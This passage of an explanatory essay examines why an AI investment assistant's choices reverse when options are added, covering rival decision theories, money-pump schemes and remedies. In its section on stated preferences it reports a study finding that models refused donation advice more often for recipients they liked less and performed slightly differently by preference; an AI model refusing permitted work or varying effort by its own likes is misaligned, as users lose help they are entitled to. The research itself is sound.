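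The overpriced fund need not have this effect on every menu. Following an example in Lim's appendix, suppose it blocks the riskier fund on two menus:

- From the riskier, steadier and overpriced funds, the assistant buys the steadier fund.
- From the riskier fund, the bond and the overpriced fund, it buys the bond.
- From all four options, it buys the riskier fund.

Ok and colleagues' theory can explain this because it allows the full menu to have no reference point. The ordered-reference model cannot, because removing either the bond or the steadier fund from the full menu changes the choice, so both would have to be the reference point.

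The theory of Ok and colleagues requires choices from pairs to be transitive, so a cycle counts against it. Freeman shows that it overlaps with Kőszegi and Rabin's theory only in the ordinary case of a single ranking. The choice between the riskier fund and the account therefore rules out one theory or the other. If the AI chooses the riskier fund, the reversal cannot come from expectations or a shortlist, and if it chooses the account, the reversal cannot come from a blocking decoy.

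Another test is whether the new choice is at least as good as the reference point on every criterion, since only such an option can replace the previous choice. If safety is a criterion, the guaranteed account cannot be pushing the assistant towards the steadier fund, which is less safe than the account. A researcher must know the criteria to apply this test, but an experiment can limit the possibilities by describing options with only two or three attributes.

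### Limited attention and salient attributes

Limited attention could explain the assistant's reversal if the assistant always prefers the steadier fund but overlooks it when the account is missing.

Lim shows that an explanation of this kind is always available when each menu has a single chosen option. In Lim's construction, the chooser notices only the reference point and the option it picks on each menu, and it ranks options in the reverse of the reference order. The reference point is therefore the worst option on the menu, so the chooser prefers the other option it notices. Removing any option it overlooked changes neither the reference point nor the choice, as the theory requires.

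Limited attention also explains choices that the ordered-reference model cannot. If a chooser picks b from {a, b, c} but rejects it in both {a, b} and {b, c}, they may prefer b throughout but notice it only when all three options are offered.

Ties can rule out limited attention as an explanation. Suppose a chooser is indifferent between a and b on a menu of a, b, c and d, and indifferent between b and c when d is removed. With a single ranking, a, b and c must then be equally good, so the chooser must have overlooked a on the second menu. Removing a as well should therefore leave it indifferent between b and c. If it now picks only b, limited attention can't explain its choices, but the ordered-reference model can, by assigning a different utility function to each of the three menus. This test is difficult to run on language models because an experimenter would need a great many answers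 to distinguish a tie from a weak preference.

Limited attention is less likely to explain a reversal when the menu is short. A language model might well overlook one of 18 watches, but it is much less likely to overlook one of two funds described in a short prompt. An experimenter can make an oversight even less likely by requiring the model to state the return and risk of every option before it chooses. If the reversal still occurs, limited attention is a poor explanation.

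Salience theories, which Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer pioneered, explain reversals by the extra weight that attributes receive when they stand out on a particular menu. Kıbrıs and colleagues point out that in salience theory the reference point determines which attribute stands out, whereas in their own account the most noticeable option becomes the reference point.

In a simplified version, suppose the assistant scores each option on return and safety, and doubles the weight of whichever attribute varies more across the menu. The options are:

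| Option | Return | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier fund | 8 | 4 |
| Steadier fund | 5 | 6 |
| Lottery ticket | 6 | 0 |
| Guaranteed account | 1 | 10 |

With only the two funds, return varies by 3 points and safety by 2, so return counts double. The riskier fund scores 20 and the steadier fund 16. Adding the lottery ticket makes safety vary by 6 points, so safety now counts double and the steadier fund wins with 17 to the riskier fund's 16. Adding the account instead makes return vary by 7 points and safety by 6, so return still counts double and the assistant keeps the riskier fund.

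Lim's risk model predicts the opposite in both cases. The lottery ticket should have no effect because it isn't the safest option, while the account may make the assistant more cautious. With other numbers, salience could also produce a switch when the account is added, so the lottery ticket is the more useful test. However, the ticket could be the reference point in the general ordered-reference model. To test that version, the experimenter can first add an account known to be the reference point, then a ticket that ranks below it in the reference order. If that order is fixed, the ticket can't change how the assistant ranks the two funds, but it can still change which attribute stands out.

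The two theories overlap. Kıbrıs and colleagues note that their model's utility functions can include ones based on salience. If the most noticeable option alone determined which attribute stood out, we could not tell from any set of choices whether to describe the cause as a reference point or a salient attribute.

### Reversals with unchanged preferences

*Games and Decisions* (R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, 1957) describes a diner who orders salmon rather than steak in an unfamiliar restaurant. He then learns that the kitchen also serves frogs' legs, and changes his order to steak. He doesn't want frogs' legs, but a restaurant that serves them probably has a good cook.

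Suppose a well-cooked steak is worth 10 to him, a badly cooked one 0, and salmon 6 either way. If he thinks the cook has a 50% chance of being good, the steak is worth 5 and he orders salmon. If the frogs' legs raise that chance to 80%, the steak is worth 8 and he orders steak. His utility for each dish stays the same, and only his beliefs about the cook change.

His choices also fit the ordered-reference model, with frogs' legs as the reference point, so the two menus alone cannot distinguish the explanations. An experimenter can distinguish them by letting the diner know beforehand that the cook is excellent. If frogs' legs affected his choice only by giving him that information, adding them to the menu should then make no difference.

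A guaranteed account could inform an investment assistant in a similar way. Its presence might suggest that the client is close to retirement or has asked for safe products. Jev may have used added labels as evidence in the same way, although its task was classification. The experimenter should therefore state the client's age, goals and tolerance for risk in every prompt, along with where the menu came from. If the reversal disappears, the assistant was probably using the account as information. Another prompt could say that the account exists but is closed to new customers. The assistant would still have the information, but the account could no longer be the reference point in Lim's model because it would not be on the menu.

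Adding an option can also change what it means to choose another one. In Amartya Sen's example, a guest is offered a bowl of fruit with one apple left. The guest would like the apple but takes nothing, because taking the last one would be rude. If the bowl held two apples, the guest would take one. The extra apple reverses the choice between an apple and nothing, even though the guest likes apples and cares about manners as much as before.

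The reversal disappears if we describe the options more fully. "Taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving one" are different acts, and a single ranking can put taking nothing above the first and below the second. But if every menu can change the description of every option, no choices could ever be inconsistent. The researcher therefore has to say in advance which differences matter and test them separately. For example, the host could mention that there are more apples in the kitchen. If the guest then takes the single apple from the bowl, manners were the reason for leaving it before.

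When the account is available, the assistant can buy the riskier fund only by turning down a guarantee on the client's behalf, and the client may ask why if the fund loses money. A test can keep the menu the same but change what the choice implies, for example by stating that the client has already considered the account and doesn't want it. If this removes the reversal, the assistant was responding to what turning down the guarantee implied, and the reversal might be reasonable.

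### Misread menus

*Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) models an AI system that has a fixed ranking but can misread the menu. The system picks the best option from the menu as it understands it, which may leave out real options or include some that aren't there. In the paper's example, a user asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation. The system defines economics more broadly than the user does, so it recommends a paper from a political science journal.

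The misreadings must meet one condition. If one menu contains another, the system's reading of the larger menu must include everything in its reading of the smaller one. For example, a system can misread both "economics" and "social science", but it must still treat economics as part of social science.

Suppose the assistant prefers the steadier fund but misreads the two-fund menu as containing only the riskier one, and reads the menu correctly when the account is added. Its choice would switch from the riskier fund to the steadier one, which is the familiar reversal. An observer who trusted the choice between two funds would wrongly conclude that the assistant liked risk.

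The restriction makes this explanation easy to test. If the assistant reads the two-fund menu as containing only the riskier fund, it must read a menu with only the steadier fund the same way, and so recommend the riskier fund when it isn't on offer. Now suppose a system recommends the right option whenever only one is on offer. The restriction then implies that its reading of any larger menu includes every option actually there. If it also never picks an option from outside the menu, it must always pick the best one on it, so its choices satisfy WARP. This kind of misreading therefore cannot explain a reversal by a system that passes both checks.

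Kops and Tsakas also derive a test that doesn't depend on menus with one option. It rules out choosing a from {a, b}, b from {a, b, c}, and a again from {a, b, c, d}. The two switches would require the chooser to rank b above a and a above b.

A language model might read a fund's details correctly on a short menu but overlook them in the middle of a long one. A change in choice caused this way is closer to limited attention than to a shift in reference point, and testing the model on one option at a time would not detect it. The experimenter can ask the model to copy out the menu before choosing, and can compare its stated reasons with the figures in the prompt.

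### Imitation of people

A language model might also produce reversals because its training text describes people who make them. This would explain where the pattern came from, but Lim's theory could still describe it. If people are more cautious when a safe option is available, a model that copied them could fit the theory as well as they do. But if the copying is shallow, the reversal could depend on whether a prompt resembles situations that people have written about.

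In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested this kind of copying with two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B that the currencies were worth the same but that people treated them differently. In one version, people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, 26 Tenits to 28 Tanas, and so on. In the other, the currencies were swapped. They ran each version in 100 separate sessions per model, 400 in total.

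The language models then chose between a lottery and a safe amount. The lottery paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability, so it was always worth 10 units. The safe amount was 10, 8 or 5 units of one currency. When it was 10 units, 37.5% of the simulated choosers took it in the currency people preferred but not in the other. When it was 5 units, copying people meant giving up half the value, but 17.0% still did so.

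In a second experiment, people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, and 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas. Anyone who wanted more money would do the same, so these choices are no evidence that people prefer Tenits. The language models favoured the chosen currency about as strongly as before. GPT-4o inferred a preference for it in every written answer.

A third experiment used coin tosses that would either win $6 or lose between $2 and $7. The prompt described people who were either averse to losses or drawn to gains, and the researchers estimated how much each language model weighted losses relative to gains. A weight of 1 means losses and gains count equally.

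| Behaviour described in the prompt | GPT-4o's weight on losses | Qwen's weight on losses |
|---|---|---|
| Averse to losses | 1.22–1.26 | 1.74 |
| Drawn to gains | 1.07 | 0.93–0.94 |

The ranges cover two versions of the prompt, one describing 10,583 people and the other 43. The sample size made almost no difference, although a small sample is much weaker evidence about people in general.

Yechiam and Tarabeih also gave the language models abstracts of scientific reviews that presented loss aversion as a bias. GPT-4o's own weight was 1.79 after an abstract that reported a weight of 1.96 in people, 1.04 after one that reported 1.07, and 1.09 without an abstract. Qwen's weight moved in the same direction but much less, from 1.05 to 1.17. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, which could reasonably be read as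 an instruction to choose as the people in the abstract did.

In all these experiments, the descriptions of human behaviour were in the prompt. The results show that two older language models copied behaviour they had just read about, but they don't show that human choices in training text caused the models' other biases. To test for that cause, researchers could train two copies of a small language model on texts that differ only in how people respond to a guaranteed option, then give both copies the same menus.

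A simpler experiment would apply the currency design to menus. The experimenter would tell the assistant in one prompt that people become more cautious when a guaranteed account is available, and in another that they become bolder. If the assistant's reversal changes to match the description, imitation is at least part of the cause. If it doesn't, the assistant may still have learned the pattern during training. The experimenter could then invent products and attributes that no one has written about and check whether the reversal still appears.

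Showing a language model several decisions together may make it copy people's described behaviour less. When GPT-4o answered for all the coin tosses at once, the described behaviour affected only the toss with equal gains and losses, where following people cost nothing on average. Answers to separate and joint questions can therefore differ because of how strongly the model imitates people, rather than because of a new reference point.

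### Telling the explanations apart

The table lists observations that would favour each rival over the ordered-reference model, and others that would count against the rival.

| Explanation | Would favour it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations | Revealing the account late has no effect, but announcing it early does | An option wins both its pairs but loses when all three are available |
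| Shortlist | The four choices that only a shortlist explains | An option wins both its pairs but loses when all three are available |
| Blocking decoy | A decoy works on two menus but not when they are combined | Choices from pairs form a cycle |
| Limited attention | An option wins from three but loses both its pairs | The reversal survives when the system must describe every option |
| Salient attributes | A lottery ticket changes the choice between the funds while the account is present | Only adding or removing the account changes that choice |
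| Information | Mentioning an unavailable account has the same effect as offering it | The reversal remains when every prompt gives the relevant facts |
| Changed meaning | The reversal disappears when the client has already rejected the account | The reversal remains |
| Misread menu | The system recommends the wrong option when only one is on offer | It reads single options correctly and never picks from outside the menu |
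| Imitation | The reversal follows the human behaviour described in the prompt | The reversal also appears with invented products, whatever the prompt says about people |

Choices alone cannot distinguish an explanation based on expectations from one based on a shortlist with a transitive final ranking, because both allow the same choices. They also cannot show that a pattern without ties comes from changing reference points rather than limited attention. Explanations based on information or changed meaning are even more flexible, because each can in principle give every menu its own ranking. Experimenters can test these two explanations only by changing what the prompt says about the menu.

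The assistant's written reasoning can narrow the possibilities. If it never mentions the steadier fund on the two-fund menu, the assistant may have overlooked that fund. A remark that the client "must want safety" suggests that the assistant took the menu as information about the client, and a claim that most investors would prefer a guarantee suggests imitation. But a language model may write a reason that had no influence on its answer. To check, the researcher can remove the remark, let the model continue from that point, and see whether its choice changes.

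Limited attention is the hardest alternative to rule out, but internal measurements could help. Suppose researchers can estimate how highly a language model values each fund from its internal activity. If adding the account changes the model's preferences, the estimated values of the two funds should shift relative to each other when the account appears. If the model instead overlooked the steadier fund on the shorter menu, the signal for that fund's value should be weak or missing there, but the funds should rank the same whenever the model registers both.

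The researchers would still have to show that these values affect the choice. They could copy the activity associated with the account from one prompt into a prompt of the same length without an account, as Rios-Sialer and colleagues did with time horizons. If the model then switched to the steadier fund, that would show that this activity can cause the reversal. To test whether it does so by changing preferences, they would also need to check whether the order of the two funds' estimated values reverses.

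## Deciding whether the pattern is an error

If testing shows that the guaranteed account acts as the investment assistant's reference point, the client still has to decide whether that is a fault. Three claims are easy to confuse: that the assistant's choices can be explained, that they are coherent, and that they are acceptable.

A good fit to the ordered-reference model supports the first claim. It supports the second only for menus that share a reference point because, under the model, the assistant can rank the two funds one way when the account is on the menu and the other way when it isn't. A good fit is not evidence for or against the third claim. Few people would want their savings managed by a gambler who doubles the stake after every loss, even though that gambler's behavior is easy to explain and follows a strict rule.

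### A trader who controls the menu

The usual argument against inconsistent choices is that someone could exploit them. For example, the chooser in the earlier discussion of Lim's risk model prefers q2 (an 85% chance of $4,000) to q1 (a 45% chance of $4,000 and a 50% chance of $3,000). When the menu also has a sure $3,000, the chooser prefers q1.

Suppose the chooser holds q1 and a trader offers a series of swaps. For each swap, the trader charges half a percentage point of the chance of $4,000, worth $20 on average. The trader adds the sure $3,000 to every second offer and then withdraws it. The percentages in the table are the chances of $4,000.

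| Offer | Sure $3,000 on the menu? | Keep | Swap | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | q1 at 45%: 0.840 | q2 at 84.5%: 0.845 | Swap |
| 2 | Yes, worth 0.840 | q2 at 84.5%: 0.845 | q1 at 44%: 0.860 | Swap |
| 3 | No | q1 at 44%: 0.830 | q2 at 83.5%: 0.835 | Swap |
| 4 | Yes, worth 0.840 | q2 at 83.5%: 0.835 | q1 at 43%: 0.850 | Swap |

After four swaps the chooser holds q1 again, but with a 43% chance of $4,000 instead of 45%, an average loss of $80. Both of its utility functions rank the new gamble below the original, so it is worse off by its own standards whichever menu we consider.

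The trader can't continue forever, because the chooser can take the $3,000 whenever it is on the menu, and prefers it once the chance of $4,000 in q1 falls below 42%. The trader can therefore take at most three percentage points, or $120 on average, before the chooser takes the $3,000, however small the fee. A smaller sure sum would allow more rounds if it made the chooser just as cautious.

Buchanan and Foster warn that if a language model's choices cycle, a counterparty could use them to extract wealth from the principal. But this trader can profit even though the chooser's choices from pairs fit a single ranking and so don't cycle. A model could pass a transitivity test on pairs and still lose money to someone who controls which options it is offered.

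The trader also has to know how the chooser responds to each menu. This is realistic for an online seller, which can list or withdraw products at will and may be able to query the same AI model in advance to look for reversals. The assumption that the chooser treats each offer as the last is harder to defend.

### Looking ahead

*Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, uses schemes like this one to defend expected utility theory. Gustafsson accepts a scheme as evidence of irrationality only if the victim knows the whole scheme in advance, since losing to someone better informed need not be irrational.

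Suppose the trader announces the first two offers and explains that refusing the first one ends the trading. The chooser can then reason backwards from the second offer, where it would swap q2 for q1 at 44% because the sure sum is on the menu. Accepting the first offer would therefore leave it with q1 at 44% instead of the 45% it already has, so it refuses and loses nothing.

Other schemes work even against a chooser that looks ahead. In the book's main example, the victim prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and starts with A. The exploiter first offers to stop dealing for a small fee, leaving the victim with A. If the victim refuses, the exploiter offers B for A, and if the victim refuses again, C for A. The victim would accept C at the last step, so the second step is a choice between B and C, and the victim would take B. The first step is therefore a choice between B and paying to keep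 A. The victim prefers A by enough to pay the fee, even though refusing all three offers would have kept A for free.

We can adapt this to the chooser with changing reference points, and it takes only two steps:

1. The chooser holds q1. The trader puts the sure $3,000 on the menu and also offers to end the dealing for half a percentage point, which would leave the chooser with q1 at 44.5%.
2. If the chooser declines both, the trader withdraws the $3,000 and offers to swap q1 for q2 free of charge.

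With the sure sum gone, the chooser would take q2. It can foresee this at step 1, when the sure sum is still available and it values q2 at 0.85. It values q1 with a 44.5% chance of winning at 0.865, so it pays the fee, even though it could have kept q1 at 45% by turning down every offer. The trader could have charged almost two percentage points, or nearly $80 on average.

In effect, the chooser pays to prevent its own later choice. This differs from the book's schemes, where preferences stay constant throughout, but it keeps the book's assumption that a choice should depend only on what the chooser can still obtain. That assumption makes the chooser less cautious at step 2, once the $3,000 is no longer available.

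Reasoning backwards assumes that people would act rationally, and trust themselves to do so, even in situations they could reach only by acting irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) point out this weakness in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. The problem doesn't arise when the recommended choice at every step ends the dealing, as it does in the two-step scheme.

### Keeping to a plan

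The chooser might instead plan at the start to keep q1 and then refuse every offer. *Money-Pump Arguments* considers six versions of this reply and rejects them all. Its objections are easiest to see at step 2 of the scheme, where the chooser has planned to keep q1 but now prefers q2:

- If it keeps q1 anyway, it acts against its own preference.
- If making the plan changed its preferences, it avoids the loss only by giving up the preferences that the argument was meant to discredit.
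- If making the plan left it unable to accept q2, it had an extra option at the start, to bind itself, which was not part of the scheme.
- If it cares about keeping to plans for their own sake, or about not being exploited, it gives weight to something it can no longer change.
- If it follows plans only when it has no preference against doing so, it takes q2 and the plan is useless.

The book also argues that making a plan doesn't remove the ability to break it. That argument relies on what planning is like for people, so it is weaker for software, where a developer can block certain trades altogether.

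*There are no coherence theorems*, a 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no theorem shows that an agent risks choosing a strategy worse than another available one unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility. The essay challenges a related argument that such theorems exist and that advanced AI will avoid these worse strategies, and so will act like an expected-utility maximiser.

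An agent can avoid these losses by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already turned down. This rule need never conflict with the preferences of an agent that merely finds some options impossible to compare, but it can conflict with our chooser's. In the trader's original scheme, the rule forbids the second swap, because q1 at 44% is worse than the q1 at 45% that the chooser gave up. But with the sure sum on the menu, the chooser prefers to make that swap.

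Gustafsson objected to a proposal of this kind, arguing that an option the agent could have chosen earlier should not concern it later. The objection is serious if we want to know whether the chooser's preferences are rational. A client has less reason to worry about it, because the rule protects the client's money even when it overrides what the assistant currently prefers.

The likelihood of exploitation also matters differently to a philosopher and to a client. *Money-Pump Arguments* holds that it is irrelevant because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on the situations they happen to meet, and the book does not try to show that cyclic preferences usually do harm. A client may reasonably ignore the risk if their assistant only ever sees menus from a trusted pension provider, but perhaps not if it bargains with strangers. *Money Pump with Foresight* describes a scheme that can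 exploit even agents who look ahead, but it also questions whether being exploitable proves irrationality at all.

### What a chooser may reasonably care about

People who think rationality requires WARP can argue for it without mentioning traders. If q1 is the better gamble, a sum of money that the chooser turns down cannot make it worse. If the added option does change something important, such as whether taking an apple means rudely taking the last one, they can include that in the description of the options and then apply WARP.

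To keep redescription from excusing every choice, *Money-Pump Arguments* proposes treating two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. In its example, someone prefers staying home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. These preferences look cyclic, but staying home is cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering. Since it is reasonable to care about cowardice, staying home counts as a different outcome in each comparison, and the preferences are not cyclic.

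We can also ask whether, for the investment assistant's client, owning the riskier fund after turning down a guarantee is a different outcome from simply owning the riskier fund. The assistant's two choices conflict if rationality requires the client to be indifferent between these, but not if the client may reasonably care about the difference. We can't use the rule to settle this without judging what is worth caring about, and the book acknowledges that restricting preferences in this way departs from a purely formal theory.

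Sen (1993) goes further in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, arguing that we cannot determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. On this view, we can tell from the assistant's choices alone that it violates WARP, but not whether anything is wrong.

Formal tests can still be useful despite Sen's argument. In response to it, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) define rationalisable choice conditional on an external norm in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*. This suggests writing down the client's norms before testing the assistant's choices. If the client says only return, risk and fees should matter, an unchosen account gives the assistant no reason to switch funds.

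A further experiment can show which description fits the assistant. In a fresh prompt, the experimenter tells it that it has already turned down the guaranteed account, that the account has since closed, and that it must now choose between the two funds. If the assistant is cautious because it has turned down a guarantee on the client's behalf, it should still buy the steadier fund. If only the current menu matters, as in Lim's model, it should return to the riskier fund.

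The result also affects how much a trader could exploit the assistant. If the assistant returns to the riskier fund, it may keep paying as the trader repeatedly lists and withdraws the account. An assistant that stays cautious after the first refusal would pay for at most one round.

### Comparing options when choices conflict

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) offer a method for judging what is better for someone whose choices conflict, without deciding which choices reveal the person's true preferences. The method counts x as better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available. If the person sometimes chooses x and sometimes y when both are available, the method does not rank them.

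One of Bernheim and Rangel's examples has the same form as our diner's cycle. Fish is better than steak, and steak is better than pasta, because the diner never chose the worse dish when the better one was on the menu. Fish and pasta are unranked, since the diner chose pasta from the pair and fish from the full menu. Bernheim and Rangel prove that "better" in this sense can never form a cycle if we know the choices from every finite menu. They also prove that any other criterion that never overrules a choice ranks fewer pairs.

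For the gambles, the criterion doesn't rank q1 against q2, so neither swap counts as an error on its own. It does rank q1 at 45% above q1 at 43%, because the chooser would never pick the worse version when the better one is available. The trader's full series of swaps therefore counts as a loss.

The criterion is conservative. Applied to the earlier table of the assistant's choices from 11 menus, it shows only that the account is worse than every other option. It doesn't rank the bond and the two funds against one another, because the assistant chooses each of them over each of the others on at least one menu.

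Bernheim and Rangel also consider people whose choices depend on an arbitrary anchor, such as a number that someone mentions, but are consistent for any given anchor. In that case x is better than y exactly when the utility functions for all the anchors rank x above y. This resembles Lim's model, but Bernheim and Rangel's result requires every anchor to be possible with every menu, which isn't the case when the menu sets the reference point. If all of Lim's utility functions rank x above y, x is still better by Bernheim and Rangel's criterion. But x can also be better when one function disagrees, as long as the chooser would always take that function's reference point over both x and y.

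To reach a firmer verdict, we have to disregard some of the choices. Bernheim and Rangel allow this, for example when a situation confuses or manipulates the chooser, but want the reasons stated openly. They describe someone who chooses strawberry jam over any other single flavour but takes nothing when offered thirty flavours. The person may really prefer nothing, or may be overwhelmed by the long list, and the choices alone are consistent with both explanations. Likewise, an evaluator who disregards what the assistant chose from a long menu needs evidence that the assistant handles long menus badly.

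### A model that chooses for a principal

When an assistant invests for a client, the client's own preferences supply the outside standard that Sen asks for. The assistant is in error if its choices change with the menu in a different way from the client's preferences. Becoming cautious when a guarantee is available misrepresents a client who would not do the same, but even an assistant that satisfies WARP perfectly misrepresents a client who really wants to take less risk in that case.

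Most clients may not be like this, since adding a very safe option usually caused no reversal in Lim and Ravaioli's experiment. Buchanan and Foster point out that principals cannot specify their preferences in advance for every decision a model will face, so the model uses its own default for the rest.

The evaluator should compare how the client's and the assistant's choices change between menus, because high overall agreement can hide the problem. Suppose both choose between 20 pairs of funds, once with the account on the menu and once without it, and they agree on 36 of the 40 choices. If the client never switches and the assistant switches on four pairs, all four disagreements come from the account's presence, and each of the assistant's switches misrepresents the client.

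Sometimes the client's own choices reverse too. Bernheim and Rangel distinguish features of an experience, which stay the same whoever makes the decision, from features of the act of choosing, which change when someone else takes over. A car's colour is a feature of the experience because it means the same to the owner even if a planner chooses between red and green.

Suppose the client would feel worse about losing money in a fund after passing up a guarantee. The client would feel this even if the assistant made the choice, so the assistant should take it into account. But if the guarantee affects the client only by drawing attention to risk at the moment of choice, that cause is gone when the assistant chooses. The client's two choices then conflict as guidance for the assistant. The evaluator can show the client both choices, explain that only the account differs, and ask which fund the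 assistant should buy in each case.

A reversal can also look less important than it is. Buchanan and Foster find that instability shows only when a model is nearly indifferent, but an assistant with almost no preference between two funds may be choosing for a client who strongly prefers one of them.

### A model that reports its own preferences

A user can also ask a model what it prefers without asking it to represent anyone. There is then no principal whose preferences we can compare with the model's answer, so we have to ask what the answer is evidence of.

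Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested whether stated preferences predict what models do in separate conversations. They asked five frontier models to compare 72 possible recipients of donations in pairs, and to rank 36 of the same recipients in a single list. They then looked at three kinds of behaviour:

- **Advice.** When a user asked which of two recipients to support, all five models tended to recommend the one they had said they preferred. The correlations between the two rankings ran from 0.94 to 0.98. The prompt acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged models to use their own preferences.
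- **Refusals.** All five refused more often to give donation advice when it involved recipients they liked less, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83.
- **Performance.** The models answered reading questions after learning that correct answers would earn money for a particular recipient. Two did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no significant relationship. The gap between the most and least preferred recipients was under one percentage point. On longer tasks with software tools the researchers found no effect, although the test was too small to detect a slight one.

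A model's stated preferences are good evidence of what it will recommend but poor evidence of how hard it will work. Slama and colleagues think the preferences probably reflect associations learned in training rather than goals the models pursue. Their experiments kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so the results may not hold for models that deliberate.

The study's two methods give a rough indication of whether preferences changed with the options offered, although it did not test this by adding options. The rankings from pairs and from the list of 36 recipients correlated at 0.91 to 0.92. Over 36 recipients, a correlation of 0.91 corresponds to a typical difference of about four places, so several neighbouring recipients could have changed order. Random variation could explain that as easily as the longer list could.

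If a model's stated preference reverses when a third recipient appears, the next step is to present the same menus as requests for advice, in separate conversations. If the advice reverses too, users will get recommendations that depend on which other recipients they happen to mention. If it doesn't, the reversal probably comes from how the preference was elicited.

We can't say in either case that the model chose wrongly for itself, because we have no standard outside its answers for judging which choice was right. But "I prefer X to Y" is inaccurate as a general statement if the preference holds only on some menus. Many reversals would also weaken the case for saying that the model has preferences at all, since on a common philosophical view a system needs some minimum of coherence to have desires.

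### When to call a reversal an error

The evaluator should first confirm that the reversal persists when the model answers repeatedly and the options change places and letters. A reversal that passes this check is an error if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. **It misrepresents the principal.** With the relevant facts in view, the principal's preferences do not change in the same way.
2. **It rests on a mistake.** The model misread an option, or drew a conclusion from the menu that the prompt contradicts. Taking the account as a sign that the client is about to retire is a mistake if the prompt gives the client's age as 30.
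3. **It breaks a stated rule.** The principal said beforehand what should count, and the added option affects none of it.
4. **It leads to a plain loss.** Knowing what offers were coming, the model made choices that left the principal with something worse in every relevant respect than an option it could have kept.
5. **It contradicts a claim of stability.** The model or its developer presents the preference as holding whatever else is on offer.

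The list leaves out WARP violations because a reversal may match what the principal wants. A pattern can still be an error if it fits the ordered-reference model, since the chooser who lost $80 to the trader fits it perfectly.

The fourth condition can apply even to an assistant that copies its client's preferences faithfully. If those preferences reverse when the menu changes, a trader could exploit either the client or the assistant. The assistant may then be right about which fund the client would prefer from each menu and still be wrong to pay for the swaps.

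An error is more serious the more the principal would give up to have the other option. If the principal is indifferent between the two funds, buying the wrong one does no harm, but repeated fees would still cost money. If the evaluator doesn't know the principal's preferences and none of the other conditions applies, the reversal is unexplained and may or may not be an error, so the evaluator should ask the principal before changing the model.

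## Correcting, containing or keeping the pattern

A client can stop an assistant's reversals by changing the menus, the prompt or the model. Changes to menus and prompts are easier to undo than changes to the model, so they are usually worth trying first.

### Standardising the menu

The simplest remedy is to offer the same options in the same format every time, so that no change in the options can reverse the assistant's preference. Rajput and colleagues give similar advice to users of Jev, whose odds between two labels shifted whenever a third was added to the list. They recommend comparing probabilities only within one list, removing near-duplicates and never padding the list with unrelated options. A rule such as "act if the probability is above 70%" needs resetting whenever the list changes.

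Separate decisions can share a call to Jev. Adding as many as 128 unrelated yes/no questions to the same call changed the average probability of the correct label by less than 0.001. A chat assistant might behave differently.

A fixed menu hides the pattern without removing it. The client gets whichever preference goes with that menu, and real menus change as providers launch and withdraw products. Position effects return once the length of the list varies, and *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) points out that averaging over every order doesn't fully remove them. Suppose an assistant picks a position regardless of content 20% of the time, and picks the riskier fund in 80% of the remaining cases. Averaged over both orders, it picks the riskier fund 74% of the time and the steadier one 26%, which gives odds of 2.8 to 1. If we add a lottery ticket that it picks only because of position, the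 shares become 71% and 23%, and the odds rise to 3.1 to 1 even though its preference between the funds hasn't changed.

### Always including or excluding the reference option

If the menus have to vary, the client can hold just the reference option constant. In the ordered-reference model, putting the option ranked highest in the reference order on every menu removes all reversals. Excluding that option is less reliable, because the next one in the order becomes the reference. In the earlier example with 11 menus, the client would have to exclude both the account and the bond to make the choices consistent.

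Always including the reference option also stops the trader from profiting by adding and withdrawing a sure $3,000. The chooser then applies the same utility function to every offer and refuses the first swap. But the option has to be real, since the assistant might one day choose it. Leaving the money in cash is always possible, but it may not rank high enough to be the reference point. If larger sure sums rank higher, as Lim's 2019 draft suggests, an account that pays interest would displace cash.

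Keeping the account on every menu is also a useful diagnostic test. The menus still have to differ in some other option, because adding the account to the two-fund menu merely turns it into the three-option menu. The result depends on what caused the reversals:

| Cause | Result of keeping the account on every menu | More suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The menu sets the reference point | Reversals stop | Keep the account on the menu, if the client wants the resulting choices |
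| Random variation | Reversals continue | Collect more answers to each menu |
| Position or label | Reversals continue when options move | Average over orders and letters |
| The account suggests that the client wants safety | Reversals may stop, but the assistant may still misjudge the client | State the client's circumstances |

Even when the remedy works, including the account gives the client a more cautious assistant than excluding it would. The client still has to decide which assistant they want.

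### Scoring options one at a time

An assistant that scores each option without seeing the others can't take its reference point from them. If each option's score is stable and the assistant picks the highest-scoring option, its choices satisfy WARP.

Rajput and colleagues tried this with Jev by asking a yes/no question about each label and taking the label with the highest probability of "yes". The menu effect almost disappeared. Even with 128 labels, the ratio between two labels' probabilities typically shifted by no more than 0.02 nats. But the method was right 8.7 percentage points less often than choosing from the list. With 128 labels, it was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 84.9% for choosing from the list. They had decided in advance to count the method as a success only if they could rule out a loss of two points.

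A likely reason for the loss is that several labels can fit the same message, and finding the best one requires comparing them. The separate scorer that the researchers used as a benchmark was also less accurate on long lists. On messages where two labels were plausible, adding unrelated labels to expand the list from two options to 255 lowered the scorer's accuracy from 74.7% to 57.8% and Jev's from 72.9% to 62.7%.

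Rajput and colleagues therefore recommend using the full list to pick an answer and separate questions to get scores comparable across lists. They also propose using the separate scores only to break near-ties, or averaging Jev's choices over random subsets of the options, but have tested neither idea.

An investment assistant has no correct label to find, so the drawback would be different. In the pricing experiment described earlier, models often chose the safer of two gambles but named a higher price for the riskier one. An assistant that scores funds separately could be consistent and still take more risk than the client wants. Before relying on the assistant's rankings, the client should therefore compare them with some of their own choices.

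### Stating the principal's preference

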